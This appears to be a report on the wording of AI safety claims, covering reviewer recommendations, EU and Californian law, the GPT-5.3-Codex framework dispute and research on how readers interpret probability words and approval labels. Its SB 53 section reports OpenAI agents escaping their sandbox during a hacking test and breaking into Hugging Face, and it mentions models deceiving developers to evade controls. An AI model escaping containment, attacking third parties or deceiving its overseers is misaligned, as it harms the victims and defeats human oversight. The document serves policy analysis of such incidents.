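Developers sometimes narrow a claim without an incident prompting them to. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it three days later. It clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, and that certain statements covered only risks from failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

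OpenAI also changed the system card for GPT-6 Astra after release. OpenAI (2026) lists a change on 22 September, when the company updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the new results in an appendix. A public list of changes lets readers see exactly what a company has corrected. Anyone quoting a system card should still give the version's date, because someone who copied Anthropic's claim about its monitoring system on 8 April would have copied the broader version.

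### What reviewers want developers to report

Most of METR's recommendations are for developers to make claims that evidence could contradict. For Opus 4.6, METR wanted Anthropic to predict which kinds of long tasks the model could and could not complete. If Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 could not finish a particular two-week project, outsiders could have tried to prove it wrong. The statement that the model's abilities are limited is much harder to test.

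The suggested changes to Anthropic's staff survey are to ask more people, use neutral wording, let them answer with any percentage, and report how long each person had used the model. METR remains sceptical of even well-designed surveys of this kind, because its own experiments have shown that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It recommends adding measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

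METR also advises developers who report finding no concerning incidents to record incidents more systematically, share the records with reviewers, and test their monitors on models with known faults as a positive control. In March 2026 METR noted that Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its internal use of the coding tool Claude Code, and recommended moving closer to 100%. A monitor that checks a random tenth of sessions has a 90% chance of missing a single serious incident, so a report that monitoring found nothing is weak evidence about rare events unless the developer also reports the share of sessions it monitored.

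Alignment tests need a different precaution to keep them from becoming a form of tuning, as the groundwater modellers' "verification" did. METR suggests setting some tests aside and never using them to improve the model. A good result on those tests would be better evidence that training had changed the model's behaviour in general, not just its answers to familiar tests.

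## The words that laws and official standards use

A reviewer such as METR can only recommend clearer claims, but a regulator can penalise misleading ones. Even so, the main laws on advanced AI rarely require a developer to show that a system is safe. They require tests, published plans or honest statements, and the developer often decides what counts as good enough.

| Law or standard | Operative words | What the developer must show | Who judges | What a reader may wrongly infer |
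|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "conformity assessment" | The system meets the Act's requirements | Usually the developer, subject to later official checks | An official tested the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "perform model evaluation" | It tested the model by up-to-date methods and acted on the risks | The developer, supervised by the European Commission | The model did well |
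| EU Code of Practice | risks "determined to be acceptable" | The model meets criteria that the developer wrote and justified | The developer, supervised by the Commission | The Commission accepted the risk |
| California's SB 53, on frameworks | "write, implement, comply with" | It published a safety plan and followed it | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The plan is strict enough |
| California's SB 53, on statements | no "materially false or misleading statement" | Nothing in advance | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The state has checked the statement |

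### Conformity and acceptable risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or screens job applicants. A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a system meets those requirements, which is close to what engineers call verification. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no minimum. The developer has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

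For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the developer carries out the assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Outside bodies have a role for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. The Act also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges this, but in an internal assessment the developer does.

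These duties are not yet in force. Once they are, a school that buys version 2.1 of the invented assistant to grade exams may see a CE mark on it. The mark will mean that the developer has declared conformity, but quite possibly nobody else will have tried the assistant.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must assess and reduce the risks. "Evaluated under the AI Act" therefore has the same weakness as "evaluated" in other contexts.

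The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter promises to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". The developer writes the criteria. It normally defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to judge the risk. It must leave a safety margin for tests that may not bring out the model's full capabilities, for capabilities that improve after testing, and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

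The developer must also tell the Commission's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. This means listing some of the defeaters in advance, which few system cards do. But "acceptable under the Code" is still the company's own conclusion, which the AI Office may challenge.

### Reasonable expectation at Yucca Mountain

American regulators had to word a standard for a much longer prediction when the Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation that people nearby could receive over the next 10,000 years. Nobody could test whether the repository would stay within those limits, so the Department had to rely on models of rock and groundwater, the kind that Konikow, Bredehoeft and Oreskes wrote about.

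In its general 1985 rule for waste repositories, the EPA accepted that proof of future performance was "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". It asked instead for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, and used the same phrase in its 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would decide on the licence, had proposed "reasonable assurance", its usual standard for reactors.

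The radiation limit was the same under either phrase. The dispute was about what the Department's calculations should contain. The EPA worried that people would expect the same level of confidence as for a reactor, and that the Department would respond by assuming the worst about every input or leaving out whatever it could not measure well. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all three are that bad is only 1 in 8,000. A calculation based on such assumptions describes a repository that almost certainly won't exist, and it can hide which parts of the real one matter.

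The EPA defined "reasonable expectation" as requiring less than absolute proof. Under its definition, the analyst may not omit an important factor merely because it is hard to quantify, and must consider the full range of defensible values instead of only the extremes. Critics feared that "reasonable expectation" was a weaker standard than "reasonable assurance". The Commission didn't think "reasonable assurance" demanded extreme assumptions either, but it adopted the EPA's phrase for the period after the repository closed. It kept "reasonable assurance" for the decades of operation before that, when people could inspect the site and correct mistakes.

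This division was sensible because the two periods allow different evidence. The definition mattered more than the choice of noun, because it let a licensing judge ask whether the Department had left out a factor. Without further guidance, few people could say how much assurance is "reasonable".

In 2014 the Commission's staff found that the design met the requirements for the period after closure. But the following year they advised against authorising construction, because the Department lacked some of the land and water rights it needed.

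### California's two duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

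The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds, so a company can comply by following a lax framework or break the law by falling slightly short of a strict one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the duty as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

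Still, the duty to comply was a change. In September 2025, just as the governor signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated a safety policy it had published the month before. Under SB 53, a large developer that does the same can face a penalty.

Under the second duty, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. An exception covers statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer tests a model on 520 requests for help with weapons, gets no harmful replies, and announces that the model "cannot help anyone build a weapon". Even if the developer believes this, a court could find the belief unreasonable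 because the test can't rule out rarer failures or better methods of attack.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A California State Assembly analysis lists the good-faith exception among changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a more demanding test. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court might have had to decide whether the risk itself was too high. Its ban on false statements was narrower than California's in that it applied only to developers who made them "knowingly", but it also covered omissions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed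 the deployment ban and brought the act close to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits. Readers of any legally required audit need to know whether the auditor checked that the developer followed its framework or judged whether the framework was good enough. A company could pass the first kind of audit with a framework that would fail the second.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

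SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had done so at a launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

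The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

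OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as limiting the duty in the safeguards column, so that a model needs the safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that the existing wording is "ambiguous" and promises to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

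Calvin has the stronger argument about the wording, because a reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the column that lists its requirements. OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the framework's purpose. The framework doesn't require this protection in the High row for biology, and the autonomy passage is the obvious reason for treating cybersecurity differently.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the framework did require safeguards for this deployment, the monitoring would not have been enough by OpenAI's own account.

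Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for the capability. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

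OpenAI had used two different rules of evidence for the same model. It triggered safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out, but avoided them for autonomy because that capability had not been demonstrated. The framework was unclear about which rule applied to autonomy. Before SB 53, this would have been a question for critics and bloggers, but now the answer could determine whether a company had broken the law.

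The good-faith exception might not help OpenAI with the main allegation, because it applies to false or misleading statements. A company that sincerely misread its own framework could use it to defend having said "we comply", but the text contains no such defence for failing to comply. OpenAI could have avoided the question by amending the framework before release, since SB 53 allows changes if the company publishes them with a justification within 30 days.

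Neither critic was disinterested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI had already subpoenaed both the Midas Project and Encode, and described the subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Their reading is therefore worth checking against the framework, which anyone can do. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

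### What compliance left out

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different limit of SB 53. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the definition covers only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, concluded in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. On that reading, a company could truthfully say it had reported no critical safety incidents even after its agents had broken into another company.

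KQED also wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that claim is less certain. One part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

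Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI later wanted SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The complaint's heading cites two older and broader parts of state law, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI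 ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped.

The state has to prove these allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. But the complaint shows how an assurance about testing can itself create legal risk. The state is challenging what OpenAI told people about the experiments, so a statement that the public version was safe would not have answered the complaint.

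The White House accord of September 2026, signed by the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and by OpenAI's president, may raise a similar question. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". Falling short of this commitment does not in itself break the law, and "robust" on its own sets no level that an outsider could check. "Signed the White House accord" is therefore evidence of a promise and very little else. However, a state might try to treat a company's advertising as deceptive if the company called its controls robust while knowing that they were not.

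### Whether liability makes claims more precise

Liability for misleading statements gives developers a reason to be careful. A developer can be careful by narrowing a claim to what its tests showed, making the claim too vague to disprove, or dropping it.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The argument comes without data, but research on company disclosures gives it some support. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 lawsuits that accused American companies of misleading investors. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information, even though a 1995 law protects many forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements".

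That evidence comes from companies that investors had already sued, often for large sums. The penalty for one violation of SB 53 can't exceed 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fear of a fine should have less effect. The November lawsuit is more threatening, since the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it alleges. SB 53 also limits silence by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they deploy a new model. Developers can still choose how much detail to include, and may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

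Vagueness is the more likely problem in frameworks. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards was specific enough for critics to compare it with what the company had done, and the ambiguity around it gave the company a defence. A competitor could reasonably decide to promise only "appropriate safeguards". One dispute doesn't show that companies have done this, and OpenAI has said it will make its wording more explicit. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, without setting a minimum for what they promise, rewards them for promising less.

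Developers have a different incentive when they report test results. "The model produced no harmful output in reply to 520 test prompts" is precise and easy to defend. A vaguer sentence such as "our testing shows that the model is safe" is easier for a prosecutor to challenge, because a statement can be misleading without being false. Legislators who want the same precision in frameworks could require developers to specify, for each threshold, which test results would count as reaching it and what happens if the results are inconclusive.

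## How readers understand the words

A precise claim is useful only if readers understand it as the writer meant it. Bredehoeft and Konikow argued that the public would read too much into "validated" whatever caveats came with it. In experiments on similar wording, many people thought official approval meant more than it does, which partly supports their argument. But readers tend to take phrases such as "very unlikely" as less extreme than the writer intended.

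### Labels on AI systems

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the word "verified" on people choosing how far to rely on an AI. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Three groups got an AI adviser called FinBot, and a fourth got a human. Of the three FinBot groups, one read nothing about checks on the AI. Another read that it had been certified by TÜV, a German inspection organisation best known for testing cars. The third read that it was "mathematically verified" and came with formal guarantees that it worked correctly.

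People trusted the verified FinBot no more than the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.04 for the verified version, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.16 for the one with no stated checks. With about 130 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.2 points. This is fairly good evidence against a large boost in trust, though the study could have missed a small one.

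The results for money are less clear. People gave the verified FinBot €56,020 on average, compared with €51,673 for the version with no stated checks, but Tausch and colleagues' tests found no statistically significant difference. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true effect on the average investment could be anything from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000. The researchers emphasise the medians, €65,000 and €50,000, and suggest that verification may affect behaviour without people noticing. However, many participants chose round sums, so a few different answers could move the median a long way. Slightly more people also gave the verified version nothing (7.5%, compared with 5.4%).

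Reading about verification did change one answer. Those readers were more convinced that they understood how FinBot worked, averaging 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for readers of the version with no stated checks. The questionnaire measured how sure people felt, not whether they were right. Since the description said little about what a formal proof is, some of them may have become more confident without understanding more.

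The study tested more than the word itself, because participants also read that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly and that verification did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. An advertisement would probably leave out such limits. The money was also imaginary, and people might pay more attention to a bank's description if their own savings were at stake.

At the end, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those told of a loss rated it at 3.42. Participants also read that market conditions were one reason for the result, so a single outcome was weak evidence about the adviser's quality. The outcome still affected their judgment far more than either kind of check.

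Other research on seals is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. They also cite an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust. Seals increased trust in some studies of online shops. One proposed explanation is that a seal adds nothing once people trust the seller enough. The interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggest another possible explanation, since people distinguished trust in a label from trust in the AI system, and some worried that technical labels would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

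Warnings also seem to have limited effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Participants saw either no label or one of three. The mildest identified the system only as an AI, the next disclosed that it was sycophantic, and the strongest also explained how this could affect users.

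The mildest label made no detectable difference. The other two lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 is small. A randomly chosen person who didn't see the label would be more trusting than one who did about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels had even less effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. A caveat can therefore change how much readers say they trust a system with little effect on how they act.

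Neither experiment compared the six words with one another. Researchers in other fields have studied official wording with larger samples, and climate science has some of the most detailed results.

### Probability words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives seven phrases fixed probability ranges, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). Its reports include a table of the definitions.

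Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the phrases as defined. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought were consistent with the sentence.

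One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase within the sentence, one with the IPCC's full ranges and the other with narrower ones.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
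| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Among people who could open the table, 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four phrases tested lay fully within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% among people who had no table.

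Putting numerical ranges in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official definitions from 53% to 41%. Even when "very unlikely" appeared beside a range of "less than 10%" or narrower, the median estimate was 17%.

Confusing grammar is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results, although some of the sentences were awkward. One states that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who missed the second negative would get the meaning backwards. But other sentences with "very unlikely" had no double negative, and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

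They also suggest that readers may interpret a probability phrase differently when the event it describes is vague. In their example, readers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than when it described a sea-level contribution of no more than 4 metres. Other differences between the two events could explain this. A vague event also gives readers something else to disagree about. If the invented developer writes that version 2.1 is "very unlikely to produce harmful output", two readers can disagree about "very unlikely", "harmful", or both.

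Budescu and others repeated the Illinois campus test in 24 countries. Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the results from 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people understood the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Including the numerical ranges in the sentence again brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings, and made them more alike across languages. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

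Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the phrases meant in daily life, used the answers to set new boundaries, and checked these against the Australian and British responses. About 40% of those responses fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

This would suit a forecaster whose events have probabilities of 20% or 80%, but it would help an AI developer much less, because the harms that matter most should be far rarer than anything people ordinarily call "very unlikely". Even the IPCC's lowest phrase covers everything below 1%, so, like developers' "very low", it doesn't distinguish a rare harm from an extremely rare one.

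A reader who takes "very likely" to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended will underestimate the danger of climate change. The same error makes an AI system described as "very unlikely" to do harm seem more dangerous than the developer meant. The invented claim allows harmful replies to fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 17% would expect 170 in 1,000, about 28 times the limit. Printing the number is therefore in the interest of developers who want readers to know how rare a failure is.

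### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how well supported a finding is, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good, consistent evidence there is and how far scientists agree. One sentence can use both scales, for example by calling the collapse of an Atlantic current system this century "very unlikely" and adding "(high confidence)".

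A system card could usefully separate likelihood from confidence. For version 2.1, likelihood would describe how often harmful replies occur. Confidence would also have to reflect whether the 520 prompts resemble users' requests and whether the graders caught every kind of harm. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should generally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give the probability of an event. A developer who followed that rule would report the test result but give no likelihood of harmful replies in deployment, because nobody has checked how closely the prompts match real use.

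In practice, IPCC reports attach "medium confidence" to likelihood phrases. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed the experts who were writing the panel's next reports in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). They asked what range of probabilities each combination conveyed, then counted how many answers fell within the official range.

| Combination | Experts' ranges within the official one |
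|---|---|
| "Likely", high confidence | 50% |
| "Likely", medium confidence | 18% |
| "Very unlikely", high confidence | 42% |
| "Very unlikely", medium confidence | 20% |

The phrase "medium confidence" led the experts to give wider ranges, closer to 50%. This is a mistake under the official definitions, since "likely" means above 66% at any level of confidence. But it is a sensible way to form an overall judgment, because doubt about an analysis affects the overall probability, as it does with a safety case. The count therefore probably makes the experts look worse than they are. It also shows that readers may merge the likelihood and confidence scales even when the writer carefully separates them.

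### What people think approval means

When a regulator approves a product, most people see the approval but not the evidence. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a randomised trial on what Americans thought approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meant. The trial had 2,944 participants (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). In it, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011). Many also believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

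Participants then chose between drugs, some after reading a short explanation of what approval leaves uncertain. One of the choices was between an older heartburn drug and a newer one, whose rarer side effects doctors would have had less time to discover. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 53% of those who read the explanation chose the older drug, compared with 34% of those who didn't. The explanation worked equally well with or without added advice on how to choose.

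The other choice involved surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for what patients care about. A drug can win approval for lowering cholesterol before anyone has shown that it prevents heart attacks. Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* reports that 71% of people given the explanation chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, compared with 59% of those not given it. A benchmark score is a surrogate in much the same way, because the developer measures an AI assistant's replies to test prompts, while the buyer cares about harm in use.

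The choices were hypothetical, and nearly half of those who read the explanation still didn't choose the older heartburn drug. But a few sentences increased the share who chose it by 19 percentage points, a much larger effect than any of the chatbot labels had. One likely reason is that the explanation helped people choose between two options, whereas the chatbot labels warned them about a system without offering an alternative.

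Cherla found a similar effect in doctoral research on new cancer drugs. The share of participants willing to take the drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3% after they read about a gap in the evidence. The largest fall, of 14.6 points, came when people learned that approval rested on an "unvalidated" surrogate outcome. The same people answered both times, so some may have guessed what the researcher expected and adjusted their answers.

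These results are the best support for Bredehoeft and Konikow's argument, because many people do take an official word as a guarantee. But the two were too pessimistic about caveats. A short explanation changed many people's choices when it appeared just before the decision.

A seal can also mislead people about what was checked. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, an assurance seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers who saw it expected better products. An audit of an AI company could easily have the same effect. If an auditor confirms that the developer followed its own release procedure, customers may conclude that the assistant gives good answers. The WebTrust result doesn't show whether people can tell limited assurance from reasonable assurance, but misunderstanding what was audited is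 a bigger problem than misunderstanding the level of assurance.

### Presenting confidence to executives

Executives who decide on a release may have little technical background and little time. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues advise safety teams to show these executives a picture first, with words and numbers to clarify it. Their sample diagram rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence in the claim. The numerical confidence is low, and they expect the same might well be true of a real safety case about cyberattacks.

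They also want the wording to emphasise the bad outcome. "There is a 10% chance of harm" and "there is a 90% chance of no harm" describe the same risk, but people tend to take more risks after reading the second. For version 2.1, a safety team would write "harmful replies to fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested" rather than "harmless replies to more than 99.4%".

This advice favors caution. An executive may overreact after hearing only about failures, or become complacent after hearing only about successes. A team that wants the executive to form their own view could give both numbers.

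The third piece of advice is for the evaluator to sign a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. In it, the evaluator judges whether the system satisfies the claim, explains why the judgment is sound, and lists the doubts they explored and the evidence that could prove the claim wrong. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" also need definitions. For example, an unacceptable risk could be one with more than a stated probability of losing a stated sum of money.

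Nobody had tested these ideas on executives when the paper came out. Barrett and colleagues cite research on framing and on pictures of risk, much of it from fields such as medicine, and write that their visuals "need to be tested". They recommend a randomised trial with the intended audience, run without the people who designed the visuals. Given the climate results, the trial could check whether executives differ as much about "robust" evidence as the Illinois volunteers did about "likely", since three of the diagram's four ratings are verbal grades. The sentencing statement seems the safest of the three ideas to adopt before a trial, because it requires the evaluator to give reasons that the executive can question.

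### Whether training prevents misreading

Most of these experiments tested members of the public. Regulators, auditors and specialist buyers read safety claims for a living, so they may not make the same mistakes. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, made this argument about the climate phrases. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had "raised any serious objection".

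People who misunderstand a word rarely object to it. Each reader assumes that everyone else understands it as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication". Delegates could unanimously approve "very likely" while some had 70% in mind and others 95%.

The survey of IPCC experts, who were working on the reports themselves, is better evidence. Even in the best case, when "likely" appeared with "high confidence", only half of their ranges for "likely" agreed with the official definition. The figure was 16% among the Illinois volunteers who could look at the table. The two studies used different sentences and questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much expertise helps.

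Experience with AI may help more when the reader needs to know what a test involves. An engineer knows that formal verification proves that a system meets a specification, and would ask which specification. Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professionals who buy robo-advisers for banks, who might respond to verification when ordinary customers don't. But the officials who make the final decision are often not specialists. Barrett and colleagues mention a workshop where British regulators from several industries said they were short of technical staff, and report that fewer than 1% of new American PhD graduates in AI go to work for the government.

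A developer can't assume that trained readers will understand "limited assurance" or "adequate for purpose" in the technical sense. Readers' training is a good reason to include more detail in a report, but the report should still give the numbers and define the term.

### Whether caveats leave anything to act on

An honest writer can also add so many qualifications that readers don't know what to do. One expert in the IPCC survey complained that uncertainty statements "undermined the findings for the general public and media" and gave people an excuse to dismiss them. An AI company could likewise dismiss every worrying result as inconclusive. A regulator who reads only that a danger "cannot be ruled out" cannot tell whether to delay a release by a week or cancel it.

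The drug experiments suggest that people can act on uncertainty. After learning about a gap in the evidence, most of Cherla's participants were still willing to take the cancer drug, and about one in ten changed their minds. They seem to have weighed the new information rather than given up. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanation also included something people could do, such as choosing the drug with the longer record.

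A caveat is more helpful when it is as precise as the evidence allows. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges beside the phrases gave narrower ranges themselves, so they noticed how much uncertainty the writer was expressing. Budescu and colleagues recommend that authors use the full official range by default and a narrower one when they know more. They also recommend naming the source of the uncertainty, such as too little data or unreliable measurements, and saying whether more research could reduce it.

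For version 2.1, the developer could write:

> Harmful replies are very unlikely (fewer than 6 in 1,000) for single-message requests like those we tested. We have not tested longer conversations, and testing them would take about a month.

Given this caveat, a hospital's buyer can restrict staff to single questions, wait a month for the second test, or decide that 6 in 1,000 is already too many. (The whole example is invented, including the month.)
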